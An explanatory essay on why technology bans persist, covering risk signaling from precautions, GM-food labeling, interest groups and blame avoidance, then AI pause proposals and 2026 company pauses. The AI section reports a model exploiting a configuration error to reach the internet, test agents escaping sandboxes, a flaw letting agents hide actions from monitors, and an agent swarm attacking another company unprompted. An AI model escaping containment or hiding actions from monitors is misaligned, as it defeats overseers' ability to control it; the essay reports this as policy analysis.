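Scientists have not established that radio waves from mobile phones and their base stations harm health below the international exposure limits, but they cannot rule it out, so some governments have added precautions. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether these precautions make people trust the authorities and worry less, or whether people take them as a sign that the risk is real.

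In the first experiment, 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck read a short text about "electrosmog". Every version said that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. Some versions also described a precaution, such as keeping base stations away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's limits, which are ten times stricter. People who read about a precaution reported feeling more threatened on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = 0.009, so chance alone would rarely produce differences this large). The published statistics imply that the precautions accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

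Half of the versions also included a sentence about some scientists' doubts that the protection was sufficient. That sentence had no measurable effect, which suggests that people responded more to the precaution than to the uncertainty behind it. But the sentence may have been too weak for people to notice.

In the second experiment, some of the 84 participants read about a plan to involve residents in choosing sites for base stations. They trusted the health authorities less than those who did not read about it. They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

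Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities for *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* and again found that precautions raised concern. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran a larger experiment in nine countries for *When precaution creates misunderstandings*. They found weaker effects that varied by country, but no sign that precautions calmed people.

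Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the results of experiments on how information about precautions affects perceived risk in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*. The information raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and 0.17 for base stations (0.10 to 0.24). With a difference of 0.16, a random person who had read about precautions would be more worried than a random person who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

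Even this small effect may not come from the precautions. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* describes an experiment in which people tended to become more worried after reading a brochure about phone radiation, whether or not it mentioned precautions. This objection is weaker for Wiedemann and Schütz's study because their comparison group also read about electrosmog, but the texts with precautions were longer.

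The newest of these studies is much larger than the early ones. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, gave 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece either basic information about phone radiation or the same information with advice on reducing their exposure. The advice had no significant effect on their worry (3.44 with it and 3.31 without, on a seven-point scale) or their trust in the authorities. Their confidence that they could protect themselves was 0.37 standard deviations higher with the advice.

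A third group also read an explanation of the difference between precaution and prevention, which the researchers had hoped would reassure people. This group was more worried than the one given only basic information. In an earlier study, *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tried to improve the wording by making the messages more consistent and explaining how well the precautions worked, but neither change reduced perceived risk.

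Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they gave people advice they could follow themselves. Earlier experiments often described measures taken by institutions, such as stricter limits, which may leave people feeling dependent on others' decisions. But nobody had directly compared the two kinds of precaution. A moratorium is much more like a stricter limit than advice to use a headset.

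The Greek participants were far more worried than the Germans, averaging 4.30 against 2.55. Greece also has stricter exposure limits, so this difference fits the signaling hypothesis. But Greek officials may have adopted those limits because people were already worried. The Greeks also trusted the authorities less, which could explain some of their worry regardless of the limits.

### Labels on genetically modified food

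Lusk and Rozan (2008) reported in *Public Policy and Endogenous Beliefs* that people in a mail survey who believed the government required labels on GM food were more likely to think the food unsafe. They used a statistical model to estimate how these beliefs affected each other. But people who already fear GM food may assume that the government requires a label, and it is hard to tell from a single survey which belief led to the other.

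In *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food*, Costanigro and Lusk (2014) tested whether GM labels make people more averse to the technology by showing some people GM labels and others decoy labels about something unrelated. Seeing a GM label did little to increase aversion. The wording mattered more, because the amount people would pay to avoid GM food differed sharply between "contains" and "does not contain" labels. People also disliked ethylene ripening, which uses a gas that plants produce naturally, about as much as genetic engineering. They may have been reacting to any unfamiliar process in their food.

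Vermont provided a test with real labels. From July 1, 2016, the state required food companies to disclose genetic engineering on the package. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks, but the labels stayed on shelves for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. On a five-point scale, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose from 3.23 to 3.27 elsewhere. Relative to the rest of the country, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points.

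Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that estimates a separate trend for Vermont. Opposition there had been rising before the labels, from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016. Accounting for this rise makes the estimated fall larger, at 0.59 points.

The fall may not have lasted. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.47 in November 2016 but 3.72 the following March, almost the same as three years earlier. The labels may have had a brief effect, or the last survey before them may have been unusually high. One labeled state and two later surveys are too few to tell which. The study found no sign that labels frightened Vermonters. The EU's labels don't provide a similar test because EU shops stock almost no GM food.

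### Why a ban may alarm people more than a label

Shoppers who see a label learn something about the product and can put it back on the shelf. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that this sense of control may explain their result. A ban gives people neither a choice nor any information about the product, so they have to guess why officials acted.

Officials' restraint can also reassure people. In a model the economist Robin Hanson published in 2003, regulators care more about safety than the public does. If even these regulators only warn people about a product, consumers may conclude that it cannot be very dangerous, an inference Bryan Caplan discusses in *Robin, Radon, and Regulation*. By the same logic, a ban suggests that the regulators found a serious danger. This could explain why labels did not alarm Vermonters, but the argument is theoretical and the Vermont surveys did not test it.

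People also consider why officials acted. In an online experiment with 1,675 Americans, researchers described government rules for GM food or for a fictional preservative called Z25. Participants who believed that new research had prompted a label saw more risk in the ingredient. Those who attributed the label to political pressure did not see more risk, and for GM food they saw slightly less. People who were completely certain about GM food beforehand rarely changed their minds.

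A ban can encourage the activity it forbids. *When Consumption Regulations Backfire* (2020) reports that conservatives, but not liberals, used their phones more while driving after a law prohibited it. The American Marketing Association's *Surprise When Regulations Backfire Because of Politics* (2021) describes a related experiment with 164 people, in which more conservative participants became keener to buy unhealthy food when they read that the FDA was considering warning labels. These studies measured what people did or intended to do, not how dangerous they thought it was, and a driver who resents the law may still know that texting is dangerous.

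Laboratory effects may also fade. Participants usually answer questions minutes after reading a text, whereas a moratorium can last for decades. News reports about each renewal might strengthen the effect, or people might forget that the ban exists. Direct experience can matter more than news reports or forgetting, as it did for the Oklahoma City residents who heard sonic booms.

### From perceived danger to support for a ban

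People can see more danger in a technology without wanting to ban it. Most Germans and Greeks own a mobile phone, including many who say they worry about its radiation. People may also support a ban for reasons other than danger to themselves, as many opponents of whaling do. The Vermont study mixed opposition with perceived danger. Interviewers in Vermont asked whether people opposed GM food, while the national survey asked whether they thought it was a health hazard. Comparing changes over time removes any constant difference between the questions, but health worries and opposition do not necessarily change together.

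A ban might make people feel safer while also convincing them that the technology is dangerous. Swiss consumers need not worry about GM maize in their neighbors' fields, but they may worry about what would happen if parliament allowed it. That second worry matters more for the future of a ban. The 2026 phone study came close to measuring it. Participants rated how dangerous phone radiation would be if people took no precautions, and those who had read the advice gave ratings 0.27 standard deviations higher, although their general worry had not clearly increased. The question's wording may have led participants to think that precautions matter, but all the groups answered it, so that alone would not explain the difference.

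Neither this study nor Wiedemann and Schütz's experiments measured support for keeping or tightening the rules. If worry translated fully into votes, even a small increase could decide a close referendum. Suppose voters' worry follows a bell curve and the more worried half support a ban. Raising everyone's worry by 0.16 standard deviations would increase support from 50% to about 56%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some voters care more about prices or jobs and others never hear about the precaution.

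Many restraints also last without public fear. The FAA's speed limit and California's nuclear moratorium lasted by default, and few Americans have heard of the rider on modified embryos. Legal defaults and veto points therefore probably do more than signaling to make moratoria permanent. Signaling is most likely to matter when voters decide directly, know little about the technology and believe the ban reflects expert judgment.

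A direct test would follow the same people before and after a government lifts a ban. If they had inferred danger from the ban, they should feel safer once officials end it, unless they think the officials gave in to industry. When Liz Truss's government briefly lifted England's fracking moratorium in 2022, researchers could have compared English opinion with opinion in Scotland, where the policy did not change, although high gas prices and the political crisis would have complicated the result. Researchers could also run this test around Switzerland's February 2027 vote on lifting its ban on new nuclear plants. They would need to survey voters before and after the result, since the campaign will change some opinions.

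## Who gains from keeping a ban and who is blamed for lifting it

A ban can last because it serves people's interests, even if few of them fear the technology. Companies that invested on the assumption that the ban would continue may lose money when it ends. People who would have worked with the banned technology have taken other jobs, so they don't campaign to change the law. Officials who could lift the ban risk blame if there is an accident and can expect little credit if the technology proves beneficial. Economists and political scientists have modeled these pressures but have hardly tested their models on technology bans.

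### How companies come to depend on a ban

In *Policy Persistence* (working paper 1995, journal article 1999), Coate and Morris proposed that a policy becomes harder to remove because its beneficiaries make investments they cannot get back while it is in force. They found that the common explanation, that beneficiaries lobby to keep the policy, is incomplete. An industry strong enough to keep a policy should also have been strong enough to win it in the first place, so it would have the policy today whatever happened in the past. If adopting a policy makes it harder to remove, something must have changed after it was adopted.

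In the island republic, for example, a dredging company could convert its ships to skim oil off the harbors. As long as parliament bans the oil-eating bacterium, skimming would earn the company 5 more than dredging, and the conversion would cost 3. Before converting, the company values the ban at 5 − 3 = 2. Afterwards it values the ban at 5 + 3 = 8, because if the ban were lifted, the company would lose the extra 5 and pay another 3 to convert the ships back.

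Suppose lifting the ban is worth 5 to the bacterium's maker and the harbor towns together, and each side will spend up to what it has at stake. Before the conversion, they would outspend the company that wants to keep the ban by 5 to 2. Afterwards, that company would outspend them by 8 to 5. Parliament may have adopted the ban to protect marine life, but the ban could now survive even if scientists showed that the bacterium was safe for marine life.

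In Coate and Morris's model, a policy's value to a company rises by twice the cost of switching. If switching costs nothing, the policy has no lasting effect. Bans should therefore harden most when their beneficiaries have invested heavily in assets they cannot use for anything else.

Once the skimming company has converted its ships, lifting the ban costs it 8 and brings everyone else only 5, so even a parliament that counted all gains and losses equally would keep the ban. But Coate and Morris show that a policy can also survive when removing it would make the country richer, because each ordinary citizen loses too little from it to organize. They acknowledge that if citizens lobbied too, politicians would drop the policy. Companies can also fail to defend a policy if each one waits for the others to pay for the lobbying.

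A government may reject a useful pause because it fears the pause will become permanent. In the same model, politicians sometimes refuse a policy that would benefit everyone in the short run because they correctly expect it to continue after it becomes harmful.

A government may also have good reasons to keep an old rule. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, studied pollution limits when the damage is uncertain and every policy change is costly. They found that a forward-looking government will often avoid a change or make a smaller one. A moratorium could therefore persist without any lobbying, if changing the rules would cost more than the benefit of lifting it.

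### Sellers of GM-free food

German shoppers spent about €18.1 billion on products with the "Ohne Gentechnik" (GM-free) seal in 2025, 6.1% more than the year before, according to VLOG's *"Ohne Gentechnik" market grows to over 18 billion euros* (2026). Dairy products made up 66% of these sales, poultry meat 22.7% and eggs 9.9%. Including organic food, which also excludes genetic engineering, the total was more than €36 billion.

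For milk, meat and eggs, the seal mainly concerns what the animals ate. Producers have to buy GM-free feed, keep it apart from other feed and pay for inspections, so they make the kind of investment that Coate and Morris describe. VLOG, the trade association that manages the seal, had 365 members at the end of 2025, 328 of them companies or other organizations. In the German parliament's lobby register, it reported spending between €70,001 and €80,000 on lobbying that year and employing the equivalent of 0.3 full-time lobbyists (Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026)). This is very little for such a large market, though the members may also lobby on their own.

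VLOG asked for labels on all gene-edited products, binding rules to keep gene-edited crops separate from others, and a requirement that companies supply a method for detecting their plants. It did not lobby for a ban on gene-edited plants. The EU law of 2026 requires no label on food from category 1 plants. But VLOG's managing director, Alexander Hissting, had predicted that the change would make the seal more important, because shoppers who wanted to avoid gene editing would need it for bread, potatoes and vegetables too.

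A GM-free seal is valuable only if competing products might involve genetic engineering. A ban on growing GM crops nearby helps producers of GM-free milk because it saves them testing and segregation costs. But if Germany banned GM feed as well, nobody would have a reason to pay extra for GM-free milk. Businesses that developed around a restriction may therefore want to keep only part of it.

Campaign groups are more committed to the restriction itself. In *Die Schweiz kann anders!* (2026), published in the magazine of the Swiss GM-free alliance SAG, Claudia Vaderna warned that the EU would exempt even an apple with 20 genetic changes from risk assessment and labeling. Campaigners and the food trade often work together. For example, GMWatch's *Now the European Parliament must save GM labelling* (2025) republished an appeal from the trade association VLOG. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle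 called such partners "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and churchgoers who both wanted to stop shops from selling alcohol on Sundays.

Most campaigners act from conviction, and many could earn more elsewhere. Still, an organization with staff, donors and a mailing list can respond within days when a legislator proposes to lift a ban. The people who would benefit from lifting it seldom have a comparable organization.

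### The industry that never formed

A ban keeps an industry from gaining the workers and customers who would defend it. If airlines had flown faster than sound over the United States since 1973, their pilots, mechanics and regular passengers would now have jobs and flights to protect. The few companies that want to build supersonic aircraft have investors and engineers, but no customers who would miss the service. American clinics that might have offered mitochondrial replacement likewise have no patients who would miss it.

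Established companies can start investing in rival methods even without a ban. Coate and Morris note that before a technology is invented, its absence works much like a policy against it. Companies buy equipment that the technology may later make worthless, so it faces some opposition as soon as it arrives. A moratorium gives these companies more time to invest while the newcomer earns nothing.

It is hard to tell how large an industry would have become without a ban. Few companies lobbied against the nuclear moratoria, mostly because few wanted to build reactors. Legislators who hear no complaints about a ban cannot tell whether it prevented an industry or whether no company wanted to start one.

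An industry that grows up where a technology is allowed can do some of the lobbying against a ban elsewhere. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers already grew GM crops, challenged the EU's freeze on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization. American states that legalized medical marijuana created licensed sellers with an interest in looser federal rules. But MMJ, which had spent years developing cannabis capsules under the strict rules, went to court to stop the federal government from loosening them.

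### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Voters can reject a change that most of them would later want to keep, as Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose 100 voters are deciding whether to lift a ban on drilling. Forty-five of them own land with gas under it and know they will each gain 1. Of the other 55, 10 will gain 1 by finding work and 45 will lose 1 from noise and traffic, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 55 therefore expects to lose (45 − 10)/55, or about 0.64, and votes to keep the ban. The ban survives by 55 votes to 45, even though lifting it would benefit 55 of the 100 voters.

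If the government lifted the ban anyway, the 10 who found work would learn that they had gained, and a second vote would go 55 to 45 in favor of drilling.

The voters in this example are rational and don't mind risk. Uncertainty can also lead them to approve a change that most will regret, if a few people stand to gain so much that everyone hopes to be among them, but they will discover the mistake and can reverse it. Voters who keep the ban, however, learn nothing about their own prospects, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. A study of the technology's safety would not tell any of the 55 whether they would be among the 10 who would gain.

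Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their economies to foreign trade and later became the policy's strongest defenders. Authoritarian governments imposed the change in all four countries. These cases fit the model, but people who lost from the reforms could not protest as freely as in a democracy, so the later support may look broader than it was.

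A democratic government could offer to compensate the losers. In the example, the 55 winners could each pay a little to the 45 losers. But the winners are a majority, so once drilling has started they can vote to stop paying, which gives the losers good reason to distrust the offer.

A trial period seems a better solution, but people may not retrain or buy equipment for a change that could end in a year, so the trial may not show who would gain from a permanent one. If the trial lasts long enough for people to invest, they will want it to continue. Ciccone similarly argued, in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, that people who move into the work a reform favors will vote to keep the reform. The process that hardens a ban can therefore also protect the decision to lift it.

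### Why an official might keep a harmful ban

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep politically risky questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join whichever side is winning.

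Suppose that lifting a ban would bring society benefits worth 50, with a 2% chance of an accident that does 1,000 in damage. The expected damage is 20, so lifting the ban is worth 30 on average. The official who decides receives 1% of the benefit as credit, which is 0.5. If the accident happens, she receives 5% of the damage as blame, which is 50, so her expected blame is 1. She expects to lose 0.5 by lifting the ban, so she keeps it. With the same benefit and accident risk, she would keep it whenever her percentage of the blame was more than 2.5 times her percentage of the credit.

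This assumes that nobody blames her for keeping the ban. If people who missed the benefits blamed her for 1% of them, she would lose 0.5 either way and be indifferent. The missing industry can't lobby for the technology or hold officials responsible for delay.

Patients with a fatal disease can organize to demand faster access to new drugs. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration because they thought it approved drugs too slowly. Over the next few years, the agency created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. The activists knew that they stood to benefit and what they were waiting for, but most people who would benefit from lifting a ban on a new technology don't know that they would or what they are missing.

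### Regulators who avoided complaints

Appointed officials have reputations to protect too. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) cites a British health service manager who had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake" that people could criticize. In Leaver's model, an interest group complains publicly only about mistakes that hurt it. Less capable officials avoid complaints by favoring the group more often than they should, while capable ones accept the risk because they expect to be right.

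Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. When a power company's costs fall, the commission can open a review to cut its prices, and the company will resist. Leaver expected commissioners with short terms to avoid these reviews, because they would soon need a good reputation with other employers. The competing theory, that companies win regulators over with favors, predicts more reviews when terms are short, because companies gain less from winning over a regulator who will soon leave.

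The data covered 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Where commissioners served six years instead of five, companies whose costs had fallen most were about 12 percentage points more likely to face a review in a given year. For companies whose costs had risen most, term length made no difference. Both results fit Leaver's model. The theory about favors also predicts no difference where costs had risen, so only the first result contradicts it.

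Five states changed their term lengths during the study, and four of the five shortened them. In those five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57% to 25%. Five states are too few to rule out other causes, and the records did not always show whether the company or the commission had requested the review.

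Each extra year in a term was also associated with electricity prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver's 2007 version puts the saving at around $20 a year per household, but it assumes about three times as much electricity as an American household typically used, so $6 or $7 is more likely.

Leaver's results apply to bans only by analogy, because regulators who left electricity prices alone pleased the industry, whereas regulators who leave a ban alone please the technology's opponents. If those opponents would complain most loudly if the ban were lifted, a regulator with a secure job should be more willing to lift it than one whose term is about to end. Governments often give regulators short terms to prevent corruption, but short terms could also make regulators more timid about lifting bans.

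### Experiments on blame

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people judge an official more harshly for lifting a restriction than for keeping it when both decisions lead to the same harm. In a 1990 study of a similar question, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and asked people how many deaths from a vaccine they would accept to prevent it. Many would accept far fewer than 10. Lifting a ban is an action, while keeping one often requires none, so officials may be right to expect more blame for lifting it. But the participants were choosing what to do, not judging someone else's choice.

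Officials may overestimate how much an accident would hurt them. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that leaders who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought they showed better leadership. An official who lifted a ban and took responsibility for a bad result might therefore survive it politically. The experiments did not test whether the official would have been better off keeping the ban.

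The evidence on voters is mixed. American governors lose more support when unemployment rises than they gain when it falls, as Weaver's theory predicts. But voters seem to reward governments for expanding welfare programs about as much as they punish them for cuts. *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, also cautions that scholars often cite credit and blame as motives without understanding them well.

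### What happened when bans fell

If interest groups and fear of blame keep bans in place, a ban should end when new groups gain from lifting it or when someone else takes the blame. The nuclear repeals in Illinois and New Jersey fit the first prediction, because data centers needed more power and construction unions wanted the work. But they are weak evidence for it, since higher demand for power also made new reactors more useful, and legislators who cared only about the public interest might have made the same decision.

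Since President Trump's 2025 order on supersonic flight, FAA officials who propose to end the ban are following instructions, and residents who dislike the result can blame the president. Even so, the agency proposed a limit that should keep booms inaudible. It lacked data on how loud a boom people would tolerate, but an official who only wanted to avoid complaints would have chosen much the same limit.

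An order from the top failed to end England's fracking moratorium in 2022. Liz Truss took responsibility for lifting it, but members of Parliament from areas with shale still had to face their own voters. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium before any resident could find out whether they would gain from fracking. The arguments of Coate and Morris and of Fernandez and Rodrik both imply that he would have found this harder after five years of drilling.

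European governments have long let the European Commission take the blame for GM crops. When they deadlock over an import, the Commission approves it, and ministers can tell voters that they never agreed to it. In 2017 the Commission proposed to publish each country's vote and stop counting abstentions, so that governments would have to share responsibility. The governments do not appear to have adopted the proposal.

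According to Brookings (2013), politicians can escape the "blame trap" in two ways: by handing a decision to an unelected body, or by passing a law that automatically triggers an unpopular change at a later date. A sunset clause works like the second way, because it lets a ban end without anyone voting to end it.

### Pressure to lift a ban too early

An existing industry can push officials the other way, toward lifting a ban even when that does more harm than good. Suppose the chance of the accident in the earlier example is 6% instead of 2%. Lifting the ban now leaves society worse off by 10 on average (50 − 60). If a grateful industry raises the official's credit from 1% of the benefit to 10%, she expects 5 in credit and 3 in blame, so she lifts the ban.

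After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, the United States government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Drilling companies and their suppliers already operated there, and the halt left them with idle rigs and crews to pay. A supplier persuaded a judge to block the first version of the halt, and Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana held up the confirmation of the president's budget director in protest. The Interior Department ended the halt that October, about seven weeks early. The decision may have been right, since the department had issued new safety rules by then and no comparable spill has followed, but it came before the commission investigating the disaster reported in January 2011.

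Whaling shows how much damage this pressure can do. In the 1960s, companies had expensive factory ships that were useful for little except whaling. The whaling commission ignored its scientists and kept catch limits too high until there were too few whales left to keep the fleets in business.

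## Proposals to pause AI and how such a pause would end

Since 2023, researchers, company employees and executives have proposed several ways to pause or slow AI development. Some proposals would prohibit the most capable systems until scientists agree that they are safe, while others would only give safety work more time to keep up. AI companies have also paused some of their own work, mostly for days or weeks, and usually decided for themselves when to resume. Critics of a longer halt fear that governments would never lift it.

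### What the proposals say about ending

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which set no end date. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response.

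Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the safety of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The institute organized a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

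The statement does not name anyone to judge whether these conditions have been met, or specify how many scientists make a consensus. The first condition also concerns how developers will behave, since scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies would use it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. One signatory defended the second condition in *The perpetual technological cage*, arguing that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

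Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty for a similar halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models.

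A council that starts with the United States and China would govern the treaty, and the halt could last for decades. The draft doesn't settle the exact conditions for lifting it, but Scher and colleagues suggest several. Researchers might need a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Experts might have to agree that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, and governments might need strong controls on misuse.

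In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei went further that September, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called an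 outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Two more proposals followed in November. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to help build more capable ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. He did not say what the first limit should be.

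| Proposal | What it would restrain | Who decides when it ends | Evidence needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Unclear; governments step in if companies refuse | Shared safety rules checked by outside experts | Unclear after six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | Prohibition continues |
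| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Council led by the United States and China | Record of solved alignment problems, expert agreement, other controls | Halt continues |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Development continues |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Speed of progress | Companies at first, later governments too | Safety work confirmed by evaluators | Development continues |
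| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Using a new model to build better ones | Congress sets the length; an agency may extend it | None unless the agency extends it | Wait ends |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Models above an agreed capability | Developers together | A milestone in monitoring | Limit stays |

The waiting period would be the easiest of these restraints to end, because the company could proceed on a known date unless the agency objected. It might not slow progress much. If companies produced a new generation of models every 90 days and needed the newest model's help to start on the next, a 90-day wait would double the cycle. In practice, older models could keep helping during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

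### The companies' own pauses in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. Some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had found. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

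OpenAI chose the test and judged the result. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

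Anthropic still had three restraints in place at the start of December. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by then, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, though safety work may start at once.

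Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risks, so the delay is probably real. But an outsider can't tell whether a pause ended because the danger had passed or because the company wanted to catch up with a rival.

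Governments ended at least one interruption in access to AI models. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access.

Companies have also weakened their promises to pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training a model that needed its third level of safety precautions, it would define the fourth level and tests to warn that a model was approaching it. In 2025 it released a third-level model without publishing those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause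 unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's later delays show that it would still slow down somewhat for safety, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite.

### The fear that a halt would never end

A long halt could lead to many preventable deaths if advanced AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and a halt that continued after the reasons for it no longer applied would delay any treatments that could have saved some of them.

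In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone (0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years).

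That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting for safer methods can be better than either. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favors moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

By a rough calculation, whether a pause would benefit people alive today depends heavily on its length. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone still alive but could otherwise save them, a one-year delay would need to cut that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. During a fifty-year delay, about half of them would die, which would outweigh the benefit of even eliminating the risk.

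The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a much broader halt called the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then work out what it values before taking irreversible steps. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require something like a world government. This government would have to restrict much of ordinary life, because small changes in technology and custom add up over decades to changes that nobody can undo. It could also keep postponing the end of the reflection, because people rarely agree about values.

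### Replies to the permanence objection

Extinction is permanent too, while a civilization that survives can still build superintelligence later. Ord estimates that each year of delay costs humanity only about one five-billionth of the galaxies it could reach. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who values all future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He reached a very different result in his 2026 paper because he left out people not yet born.

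MacAskill shares some of Hanson's concern. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people might have to make some institutions permanent to prevent anyone from making one set of values permanent. He and Ord would accept that risk because they think a hurried decision could also bind every later generation.

The replies are weaker if a pause might last forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but has a probability *h* of never being lifted. If never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if (1 − *h*) × 0.95 exceeded 0.90, so *h* would have to be below about 5%. If it were half as bad, *h* could be as high as 11%. Someone who thinks humanity can flourish without superintelligence would accept a much higher *h*.

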